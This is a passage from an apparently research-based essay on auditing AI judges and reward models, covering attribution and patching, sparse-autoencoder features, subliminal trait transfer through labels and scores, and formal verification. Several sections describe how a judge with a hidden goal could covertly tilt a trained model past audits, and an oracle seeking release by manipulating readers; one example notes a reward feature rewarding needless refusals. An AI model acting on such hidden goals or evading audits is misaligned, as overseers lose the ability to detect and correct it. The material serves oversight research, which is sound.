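However, these ready-made comparisons rarely differ in only one property. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which examines judges that rate summaries, points out that causal tracing requires pairs of inputs with precisely tracked token changes and known shifts in the rating. Two ordinary answers to one question may differ in length, facts, tone and nearly every word, and any of these could explain a difference inside the network. To isolate one property, an auditor still has to write new answers that differ only in that property.

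### Contributions without effects

Attribution measures what each component added to the score, but not what the score would have been without that component, because the rest of the network might have responded differently. A model with two layers and two numbers per vector is enough to show this. Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0.

| Component | Adds | Contribution | Adds once layer 1 is gone | Contribution |
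|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | nothing | 0 |
| Layer 2 | (0, −1) | 1 | (1, −1) | 3 |
| Total | (1.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | (1.5, −0.5) | 3.5 |

Layer 1 contributes 2 of the score's 3.5 points, more than any other component. But removing layer 1's output leaves the score at 3.5, because layer 2 takes that output as part of its input and contributes 2 more points when it is missing.

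McGrath and colleagues distinguish the direct effect of removing a component from the total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output if every other component keeps its original value. The total effect is the change in the output when later components change in response. For layer 1, the direct effect is −2 and the total effect is 0. Attribution measures direct effects. To measure total effects, an auditor has to remove the component or patch it (replace its activation with one from another input) and then rerun the rest of the network.

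A layer's total effect can also be zero without compensation, if a later layer erases what it wrote. If layer 1 adds (1, 0) and layer 2 responds by adding (−1, 0), attribution lists contributions of 2 and −2. Removing layer 1 removes both contributions, so the score doesn't change.

The opposite mismatch is more worrying for an auditor. The vector (1, 2) is orthogonal to w, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. If the last layer adds it, the score doesn't change, because the only remaining step is the dot product with w. In a real model, it could still change the score slightly by making the vector longer, which affects the rescaling. With 8,192 numbers per vector, 8,191 independent directions are orthogonal to w, and an auditor can ignore information stored along them at the end of the network.

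The same information can matter a great deal earlier in the network. Suppose layer 1 adds (1, 2), and layer 2 responds by adding (1, 0). The score rises by 2. Attribution credits the whole rise to layer 2 and none of it to layer 1, even though the score would not have risen without layer 1.

A hidden goal could easily take this form. In a judge that favours its own model family, an early layer might detect that family's writing and record this in a direction orthogonal to w, and a late layer might then convert that record into an extra 0.2 points. Attribution would lead the auditor to the late layer but wouldn't show why it added 0.2. To find out, the auditor has to trace what that layer responded to back through the earlier components that produced it, to the words of the answer. The trace starts from one number, but one step back it involves thousands, and the attention blocks then spread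 it over every token in the text.

### Early and late layers in two reward models

Nadaf compared attribution with patching in two open reward models, both with 32 layers and about 8 billion weights. Skywork-Reward has a single reward direction. ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 separate objectives and combines the results with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no fixed reward direction even though it returns one number. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions for ArmoRM, which makes its attributions approximate. The comparison used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models.

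Nadaf first measured how early a preference forms. The dot product of w with the running vector after each layer gives a provisional score, and the measurement is the point where the gap between two answers' scores first reaches half its final size. In Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, and individual pairs varied much more than in Skywork.

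Attribution also ranked the last MLP block among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and in all three listed categories. In Skywork, the MLP blocks just before it were in the top ten nearly as often. An auditor with only these results would concentrate on the last few layers.

Nadaf patched each of the model's 64 blocks in turn by running the preferred answer through the model, replacing that block's activations with those from the rejected answer, and recording how far the score moved. On a helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLP blocks made the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching the late MLP blocks had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP block (30.31), the second (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). On a correctness pair, patching attention blocks in the middle of the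 network had the largest effects.

A rank correlation measures how closely attribution and patching agree on the order of the 64 blocks. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

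The evidence behind these correlations is limited. The attributions cover all 695 pairs, but the causal test used only the first pair in each of three categories. Significance tests on the 64 blocks of one pair don't show whether the result holds for other pairs. The paper also has a single author. A larger test would be feasible, since patching all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair on one graphics processor, or roughly two weeks for all 695 pairs.

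The size of the largest effect is another reason for caution. Patching should make a preferred answer look more like the rejected one, so it should move the score by roughly the gap between them. The average gap for helpfulness pairs in Skywork was 6.4, but one patch moved the score by 30.31. This is probably because the method copies activations position by position between answers with different words. Patching the first layer puts information about a word in one answer at the position of an unrelated word in the other, and the remaining layers then have to process a mixture unlike anything in training. The library includes a check for such abnormal activations, but the comparison used the ordinary patcher. Some of the dominance of early layers may therefore come from the method.

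It is unlikely to be only that. In the text-writing model that McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers also had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as one would expect if they mainly prepare information for later layers.

A further experiment in *reward-lens* adds little to attribution, though it looks like causal evidence. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, by comparing activations on contrasting texts, then added increasing amounts of each direction to the running vector. Skywork's score rose in a nearly straight line. By default, however, the library adds the direction at the last layer, where the score is a dot product, so a straight line follows from the algebra. The slopes fit this explanation, since each is close to 2.9 times the concept's alignment with w. The experiment shows that the reward direction overlaps with these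 concepts, but not whether the network uses them to compute the score.

### Whether a single output leaves more room for compensation

Nadaf considers the disagreement between attribution and patching sharper in reward models than in text-writing ones, and suggests that a scalar output may leave more room for redundant pathways to compensate. If so, having one output number makes a trace easier to start but harder to follow. Geometry gives a reason to take the suggestion seriously. In a text-writing model, changing the final vector in almost any direction alters the probability of some token. In a reward model, only changes along w affect the score, so components can vary in thousands of other directions without changing it.

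The suggestion remains untested, because the experiment included no text-writing model for comparison. Compensation is common in such models. McGrath and colleagues removed each layer in turn from a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. Each layer's contribution correlated poorly with its total effect, except in the late layers. After a removal in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost output. Some contributed more than usual, and others erased less. A reward model starts from a network of this kind, so its compensating pathways may have formed before it was trained to produce a single output. A fair test would apply the same method to one base model before and after reward training, using the same texts.

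Because of compensation, testing components one at a time isn't enough. If two pathways can both carry a hidden goal, removing either one may leave the scores unchanged, and the auditor could wrongly clear both. Testing pairs of components would catch this, but 64 blocks make 2,016 pairs, and dividing the network more finely into heads or features makes far more.

The results from Feldhus and colleagues are more encouraging. With carefully matched prompts, they could trace a single number to a small set of connections in most cases, and the sets were stable across rewordings of the instructions. But their method identifies which connections carry a difference between two prompts, and doesn't explain what those connections compute. Each task had about 100 to 500 prompt pairs, so the method would have missed a goal that affected none of them. It also failed in some cases, such as in Gemma-3-12B,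 where the top-ranked connections recovered almost none of the difference on general preference pairs, the task most like a reward model's.

### Scoring every one-token answer

An auditor can also use the output number without examining the network's internals. Every answer gets a score, so the auditor can rank answers and, if they are very short, rank every possible one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion weights. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

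The models' rankings differed more than their similar training would suggest. One model with 2 billion weights ranked "love", "wonder" and the obscure coinage "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own) near the top. Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-ranked words were slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of computer code. Some of these differences correspond to differences between the base models.

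The rankings also revealed unintended biases. Words for minority groups appeared near the bottom in both of these models, among insults or broken code. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalise the words themselves because they occur mainly in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This remained true in half of the ten models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions.

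The team compared the models' rankings with one from a website where over 12,000 people had judged 7,530 things, people and concepts in pairs. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human one, and of 0.55 with each other. For example, people ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. The site's users are not a representative sample, so some disagreement was to be expected.

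This search makes good use of the narrow output. The researchers tried the nearest equivalent on chat models, ranking tokens by their probability of coming next, and mostly got common openers such as "The" and "A". A reward model's scores depend less on what people usually write, so they show more directly what the model favours.

For this one question, the auditor knows how the model behaves on every one-token answer, so no single-token trigger could go unnoticed. This complete coverage doesn't extend to longer answers because the number of possible answers grows so fast with length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token answers. For 200-token answers, the number has more than a thousand digits.

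For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search that starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to estimate how each swap would change the score. In the 2-billion-weight model, the best single tokens scored about 4.6, but this search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4. A complete ranking of one-token answers therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the score of a slightly longer answer. The search can find overrated answers, but it can also miss them, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

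### Features that move the score

To learn why an answer scores well, an auditor needs to know which properties of the text the network responds to. An auditor who already suspects a property can start by looking for individual neurons that track it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with one of five style features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They then fixed those neurons at their median values, so the neurons no longer responded to the text. Most of these neurons were in early layers, which is consistent with the patching results.

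The intervention affected less than 2% of neurons, but it could reverse a bad judgement. The reward model FsfairX had scored a long, well-formatted and false explanation of autumn leaves above a short, correct one, and after the change it scored the correct one higher. The average effect was much smaller. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%. The neurons carried some of the bias, but most of it evidently reached the score by other routes.

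Sparse autoencoders don't require the auditor to name the property in advance. They also fit neatly with the additive split. If a sparse autoencoder rewrites the final vector as a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, then

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + a constant

Each feature in the final vector changes the score by a fixed amount per unit of strength, w · dᵢ, which the auditor can calculate without running the model again. If that amount is −0.4 and the feature has a strength of 2, it lowers the score by 0.8. The formula doesn't apply to features in earlier layers, so the auditor has to change the feature and rerun the rest of the network to measure its effect on the score.

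An early attempt of this kind, in 2024, used a reward model made from GPT-J, an older language model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six of its layers. They selected the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps, used a fast approximation to shortlist 300 features, and removed these one at a time to measure how much the score actually changed.

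Most of the features described were crude. The model penalised web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know". It rewarded saying "Thank you. No problem!" and telling the user "you're right". Removing the "I don't know" feature raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France also raised its score.

These checks show that the features had real effects but didn't account for everything the model was doing. Even with the five most important web-address features removed, answers with web addresses still scored too low. The researchers also didn't compare their method with the simpler one of reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common and editing an answer to test the guess. The simpler method might have found the same quirks in such a weak model.

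In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to newer reward models with 1 and 3 billion weights, which they trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, taken three quarters of the way through the network. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers, and asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each was to safety from 1 to 5. They kept the 32 features with the highest rating, including ones for refusing to help with crime, protecting personal data and using insults.

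A feature's label could be misleading about its role. One feature that responded to text about avoiding harm was more active on rejected answers. In one example, the rejected answer refused to explain how to perform a backstab in a video game. The feature evidently responded to needless refusals as well as sensible ones.

Most of the evidence that these features matter comes from changing the training data. Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the pairs that most strongly promoted safe behaviour, reversed the labels on some of them, and trained new reward models. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, cut the smaller model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 92.3% to 83.1%. Reversing 5% cut it to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed around 90%. Reversing random labels barely affected safety. Deleting the 4% of pairs that scored lowest on these features raised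 safety accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for random deletion.

The features are good at finding influential training pairs, which would help both an auditor and an attacker. But these experiments don't show how the original reward model used the features, because each one involved training a new model. In a much smaller, direct test, the researchers multiplied the activity of one safety feature by five. The scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 points on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. So the feature can change the score, and it is nearly inactive in ordinary chat.

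The selection method also makes *SAFER* poorly suited to finding a hidden goal. It discards as spurious any features that separate preferred from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety. If a judge favoured one company's products, the feature that best revealed this would probably be among those discarded. An auditor could keep and examine these features, but would then have many more to explain and no list of expected topics to check them against.

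Neither project reports what share of the reward its features explain. Nadaf proposes a way to measure this, which is to rank a reward model's features by how much each affects the score and test how many are needed to account for the variation in scores on new answers, but had not yet run the test. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the dictionary into the reward model itself. Nadaf's test would measure how much of the variation in an existing reward model's scores the features explain, which is simple to define because the model has only one output. A text-writing model has no single quantity whose variation an auditor could use in the same way. Even if the features explained 95% of the variation, that would cover only the last step, from the final features to the score. The auditor would still need to find out what in the text activates each feature.

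## How much influence a stream of scores can carry

A training run uses tens of thousands of scores, and together they can change a model in ways that couldn't be detected from any single score. The second half of premise 2, that a scorer can do only limited harm because a single number carries little information, is therefore true only of one score at a time.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a judge that picks the better of two answers conveys at most 1 bit per verdict. A model that writes from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens conveys up to log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, per token, and so up to about 8,500 bits in a 500-token answer. Real text conveys less because it is much more predictable than random tokens, and a predictable verdict likewise conveys almost nothing.

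If a judge labels 77,000 pairs for one training run, its verdicts can carry up to 77,000 bits, which is about 9.6 kilobytes, or roughly 1,600 words of plain text. A judge with a hidden goal couldn't use all of this capacity, because developers would notice if its labels were mostly wrong. But if it reversed its honest verdict on only 1% of the pairs, it could choose those 770 pairs in about 2 to the power of 6,200 ways, so its choice could still carry about 6,200 bits.

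A reward model's scores can carry more information than verdicts do. A score stored as a 16-bit number conveys up to 16 bits. Even if training uses only the order of the scores, ranking eight answers to one prompt can convey about 15 bits, because there are 40,320 possible orders.

Capacity is a poor measure of harm, however, because a message can be short if the receiving model already has most of the information it needs. Singling out one animal from a thousand takes only 10 bits. In the MIT lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) argue that hidden effects of training data are best understood as amplifying tendencies a model already has. A narrow channel is therefore better at stopping a judge from passing on a long list of secrets than from shifting the receiving model's preferences.

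### The low-bandwidth oracle

The idea that short answers are safe is older than today's judges. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and had the goal of escaping, and that at least one possible output would lead to its release, for instance by manipulating the reader.

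One of their two solutions was the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers its designers consider safe. The designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle answers a single yes-or-no question, and neither answer is likely to get it released.

This safety requires the oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Using separate oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle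 could supply half of a dangerous message.

A reward model partly meets the condition about future rewards, since its training loss depends only on the current pair. But nobody checks each score before asking for the next, and training combines them all. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions where giving an answer makes it come true. Scoring has this problem because a model in training writes more of whatever scores well. The scores' influence can add up without collusion, since they all come from one fixed network.

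### How training adds up small tilts

Random errors in labels largely cancel out, but consistent ones don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) follows a consistent shift in raters' judgements through the reward model and into the model trained on its scores. For an idealised version of that last step, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

(probability before training) × exp(score / λ)

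where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the scorer adds a tilt δ to every answer with some property, training multiplies the odds of that property by exp(δ/λ).

Suppose δ is 0.1 and λ is 0.05. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a tilt of 0.1 between two otherwise equal answers means that the favoured one wins only 52.5% of the time. But training multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer rather than the other by e², or about 7.4. If the favoured property is otherwise unrelated to the score and appears in 10% of answers before training, it appears in 45% afterwards.

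This amplification is limited by what the starting model already does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with an exponential function of the score among the starting model's own answers. If the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, there is very little to amplify.

These results concern behaviour that appears in the scored text. In subliminal learning, training changes a model's behaviour on a subject that the training text never mentions. In the standard example, a "teacher" model is told to love owls and then writes lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

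Syla and Li explain this by approximating the log-probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under system prompt s (a standing instruction) as a dot product, φ(s) · ψ(p, r), of two vectors with about 10,000 dimensions. An instruction to love owls moves φ in some direction v. Each preference pair pushes the student along the difference between the ψ vectors of its two responses. If many of these pushes point slightly toward v, the student ends up behaving as if it had received the instruction.

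Suppose each push has length 1, overlaps with v by 0.02 and is otherwise random. After 2,500 pairs, the pushes add up to 50 along v, and the random remainder is typically about 50 long too. After 77,000 pairs, the figures are 1,540 and about 280. Real data also push consistently in other directions, and those totals grow just as fast. The trait's share of the overall total would therefore level off, but the total along v would still grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

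*Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a conference paper with the same title as the lecture notes, uses this idea to select pairs from ordinary preference data. It keeps the pairs in which a chosen instruction most increases a model's preference for the winning response. Models trained on the selected pairs took on new personas or answered in a language that the pairs didn't contain. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs this way to promote either flattery or malice. Each selection increased the intended trait in all five models they trained, four of which weren't used in the selection. A judge that filters training data routinely makes this kind of selection.

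Keeping the student close to its starting point doesn't reliably prevent these effects. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on pairs selected by this method and found that a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model increased the transfer. They also trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when every weight could change freely, and 87% of the time when they restricted the changes as tightly as their method allowed.

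This need not contradict the formula above, in which a larger λ weakens a tilt. The formula covers behaviour that the scorer rewards directly, while these experiments measured effects on unrelated subjects. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple changes to the model, and that adopting the hidden preference may be one of them.

### Traits carried by preference labels

In these experiments, the hidden signal came from the teacher's text or from the choice of pairs. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could transmit a trait by labelling text that a neutral student had written. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations for each of many short number sequences. The judge was a second copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas.

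The researchers derived the judge's preferences from probabilities rather than written answers. They calculated how probable each continuation was under the animal-loving instruction and under a neutral one. The continuation whose probability increased most under the animal-loving instruction became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability increased least became the rejected answer. They trained the student on up to 30,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization, which uses the labels without a separate reward model. One control group used a judge with only the neutral instruction, and another swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

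The researchers then asked the student, in many different wordings, to choose its favourite animal from five options. The table shows the change in preference for the target animal relative to the neutral control, on the paper's scale. For comparison, it includes students trained directly on number lists written by a model with an animal preference.

| Target animal | Trained on the biased model's own lists | Trained on the judge's labels | Trained on swapped labels |
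|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.52 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.40 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

For cats and lions, the labels changed the student's preference in the expected direction, and swapping the labels reversed the effect. For lions, the labels had a larger effect than the biased model's own lists. For pandas, the effect was close to zero. A second round of training on new labels reduced the total effect for all three animals. When the researchers instead trained the student to imitate the preferred answers, a second round increased the total effects, which had been much weaker to begin with.

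Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per sample, which slightly understates its capacity. The judge also determined which two of the five continuations formed each pair. There are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five, so each pair could carry about 4.3 bits.

Subtracting the neutral probabilities also removed nearly everything except the trait from the labels, whereas a working judge's labels mostly reflect quality. The team then tried a more realistic judge that saw two answers and chose one by letter. When this judge was only instructed to have the trait, the effect was reversed. On every question about cats, the student trained on swapped labels showed a stronger liking for cats than the one trained on the judge's actual labels. Results were mixed when the judge had been trained to have the trait. The experiments are good evidence that labels can carry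 a trait, but not that an ordinary prompted judge would transmit one.

### Traits carried by scores in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, made the test more realistic by using the judge's whole score as the reward, without subtracting a neutral judge's score. They trained the student with a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student writes eight answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

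The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and each had a judge built from the same model as itself. An instruction or extra training made the judge prefer one animal. The student wrote either lists of invented words or lists of numbers such as 3.14, under rules that blocked the animals' names. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned it. Each run had 80 steps of 256 scores, or 20,480 in all.

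To isolate the trait, Kim and Choi paired each run with another that differed mainly in the judge's animal, for example a sloth instead of a lemur. They measured how far the two students' preferences moved apart. Of the 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, two failed a check on whether the student could write valid lists. In 18 of the remaining 46, the students' preferences moved towards their own judges' animals by a statistically reliable amount. Six of those 18 used lists of numbers.

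The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired students. When students answered freely, their choices never shifted by as much as one percentage point, and no shift was reliable after correction for the number of tests.

The evidence that the scores caused the effect is stronger. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi rewarded both students with the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the part on which the judges differed. The students learned the task as well as before and moved just as far from their starting point, but the transfer disappeared. In another test, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only their order, and the transfer persisted. The 2,560 rankings in such a run could carry at most 4.9 kilobytes.

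The judges' preferences showed up in simple properties of the lists. Judges that scored invented words favoured lists that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges that scored numbers usually favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. This preference was unrelated to the animals' real sizes, and the ordering of the animals differed between the two models. Much of the size preference remained when a judge was told to hate an animal instead of loving it, so most of the signal came from the mention of the animal rather than the judge's attitude to it.

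The judges' scores contained a detectable animal-specific signal in 45 of the 46 combinations, but the signal affected the student much less often. To affect the student, it also had to favour lists that pulled the student's preference in the same direction when they became more likely. This alignment predicted the effect on the student moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.5.

Judges built from a different model failed at this second step. Their scores still contained the animal signal, but the judges favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no reliable transfer in any combination. Judges with 8 billion weights also failed, even when they came from the student's own model family. This agrees with Anthropic's original subliminal learning experiments, in which preferences didn't reliably transfer through number lists between different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1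 and GPT-4o, which probably share a starting point.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges biased towards rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, six of the 12 combinations showed a reliable effect, but in two of them the student had moved away from the judge's bias. A judge with a hidden goal could therefore fail to move the student towards that goal, and a developer can't assume that a student will move towards its judge's bias.

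Both studies used a probability as the score. A trained reward model computes its score using a reward direction fitted to human preferences, and neither study tested whether that direction would suppress such signals or pass them on.

### Auditing the pattern over many scores

Given these results, an auditor should examine many scores together, because a tilt of 0.1 is easy to measure over many scores but impossible to find in one. Suppose an auditor writes pairs of answers that differ only in a property that shouldn't matter, and the scorer picks the answer with the property 52.5% of the time. In a sample of n pairs, chance alone moves this share by about 0.5/√n. With 3,600 pairs, the excess of 2.5 percentage points is three times this chance variation. Detecting a tilt of 0.01 as clearly would take 360,000 pairs, which is impractical for human raters but feasible for a scoring model.

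Testing many properties adds less work than one might expect. If the auditor checks 10,000 properties and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, about 8,300 pairs per property are enough to detect a tilt of 0.1. Making sure the right property is among the 10,000 is harder. Averages also won't expose a trigger that almost never occurs.

Looking at a judge's overall behaviour isn't enough either. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the part of the score that the two judges shared was 10 to 100 times larger than the part carrying the trait. They could separate these parts only because they had a matching judge with a different animal. An auditor can produce such a match for a prompted judge by changing its instructions. Kim and Choi propose doing this for a list of undesirable traits. The judge would be given each trait and then its opposite, and would score the student's own sample answers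 both times. In the experiments on rude, harsh and persuasive judges, measurements made before training identified the combinations that wouldn't transfer and the direction in which the others would first move. A reward model takes no instructions, so its auditor would have to train the comparison models.

An auditor who has no particular trait in mind can examine the whole set of labels at once. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for an instruction that would make a model produce the data without any training. It tunes a block of numbers that takes the place of the instruction, then has the model put those numbers into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number lists from teacher models with a favorite animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that proposed instructions after seeing examples from the data did not identify it in any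 run.

SALVE also worked on the preference pairs selected for flattery or malice. For almost all of the five student models, an AI auditor could usually guess the trait from the description produced by at least one of three runs. On randomly chosen pairs, the success rate was near zero. Some descriptions missed the trait or contained irrelevant details. The selected pairs were the 3% that best fitted the trait, so the signal was far more concentrated than in the labels of a mostly honest judge. When Hu and colleagues diluted the number lists with unrelated ones, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the concentration where students began to acquire the preference. If this holds for judges' labels, SALVE would mainly miss biases too weak to affect a student.

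### Whether surface statistics make a tilt easier to catch

Shared letters and number sizes are much easier to measure than an abstract goal. An auditor could measure these properties in a large sample of answers and test which ones predict the score, without understanding the network. Kim and Choi did something similar, using letter frequencies and common letter pairs for the invented words and 14 statistics for the numbers.

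These 14 statistics captured only part of the signal. Among the combinations that used numbers, they accounted for more than half of the alignment between the judge's tilt and the student's preference in one, but for none of it in the one with the largest transfer. An auditor who checked all 14 in that last combination would have missed the relevant pattern, even though the material was just short lists of numbers, which have far fewer properties to check than ordinary answers.

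Finding a tilt also doesn't reveal what effect it will have. An auditor who learns that a judge slightly favours larger numbers has no reason to connect this with sloths, and since the ordering differs between models, experience with one judge wouldn't help with another. Judges without a hidden goal have such quirks too. Surface statistics are therefore more useful for detecting a tilt than for determining whether it is harmful. To determine that, the auditor has to measure how the student responds to the favoured answers or train a small copy of the student on the judge's scores.

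A developer could instead try to remove the quirks' effect without interpreting them or knowing the trait. Using a judge from a different model family than the student seems to block much of the transfer that Kim and Choi observed. This defence is incomplete, because the pairs that Hu and colleagues selected with one model also changed students from other families.

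## Whether a judge's inputs are really fixed

Premise 3 of the argument for scoring models is that their inputs are fixed. This matters because coverage is always relative to a set of inputs. Suppose an auditor fully understands how a scorer rates answers, except that it also adds 5 points whenever a certain phrase appears. On answers without the phrase, the auditor's explanation accounts for all of the variation in the scores. Now suppose the inputs change so that the phrase appears at random in half of the answers. If the ordinary scores have a variance of 1, the phrase adds 6.25 to the variance, and the same explanation of the same network accounts for only 14% of the total.

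If a scorer's inputs come from a fixed set, an auditor can ignore any mechanism that those inputs never activate, and can trust a large random sample to be representative. The auditor can also replay recorded inputs from ordinary use, so that the scorer receives the same inputs in the audit as it does in its normal work. Replaying is harder with an agent, because its later inputs depend on its own earlier actions. If the set is simple enough to describe exactly, software can prove what the scorer does on every input in it.

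### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

The clearest example of such proofs involves ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It scores five options (carrying on as before, or turning weakly or strongly to the left or right) and recommends the one with the lowest score. Engineers first stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then developed 45 small neural networks that could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and returns the five scores. Each has six hidden layers, with 300 units in total.

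Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out an error between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that can. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. If an auditor knew which units were on (passing on a positive sum) and which were off, the network would reduce to linear equations. A standard algorithm, the simplex method, could then determine whether any input satisfies a given set of limits. But 300 units have about 10 to the power of 90 combinations of on and off, far too many to check one by one.

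Reluplex proves a property by searching for a violation. To prove that a network never advises carrying on when another aircraft is directly ahead, it looks for an input in that region for which carrying on has the lowest score. It starts from trial values that may break the ReLU rule for some units, and repairs these one at a time. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after repairing that unit five times. It also narrows the range of values that other units can take. After it had split about 10% of the units into cases, the narrowed ranges often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off. If the search finds a violation, it produces the specific input. If it rules out every case, no input in the region violates the property.

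| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for carrying on stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never to carry on (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
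| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is to carry on or repeat it | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed an inconsistency with the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The software used floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate a proof, although Katz and colleagues monitored these errors and corrected for them. They also tried to prove that a small change to any possible input changes the scores only slightly, but succeeded only for small networks.

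Verification tools have improved since then, and an annual competition compares them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) summarises the next round, which again compared the tools on speed and scalability. Some tools can now verify image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually only for small changes to a given picture. Reward models commonly have billions of weights.

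Reluplex also needs each property written as limits on the inputs and outputs. "Directly ahead" translates easily into limits on distance and angle, but nobody can translate "an answer that promotes one company's products" into limits on tokens. A proof about such answers would need a second model to recognise them, and would be only as reliable as that model. The ACAS Xu example therefore supports the premise only for scorers whose inputs are a few meaningful numbers, and almost no judge of text has such inputs.

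### Dictionaries fitted to one kind of text

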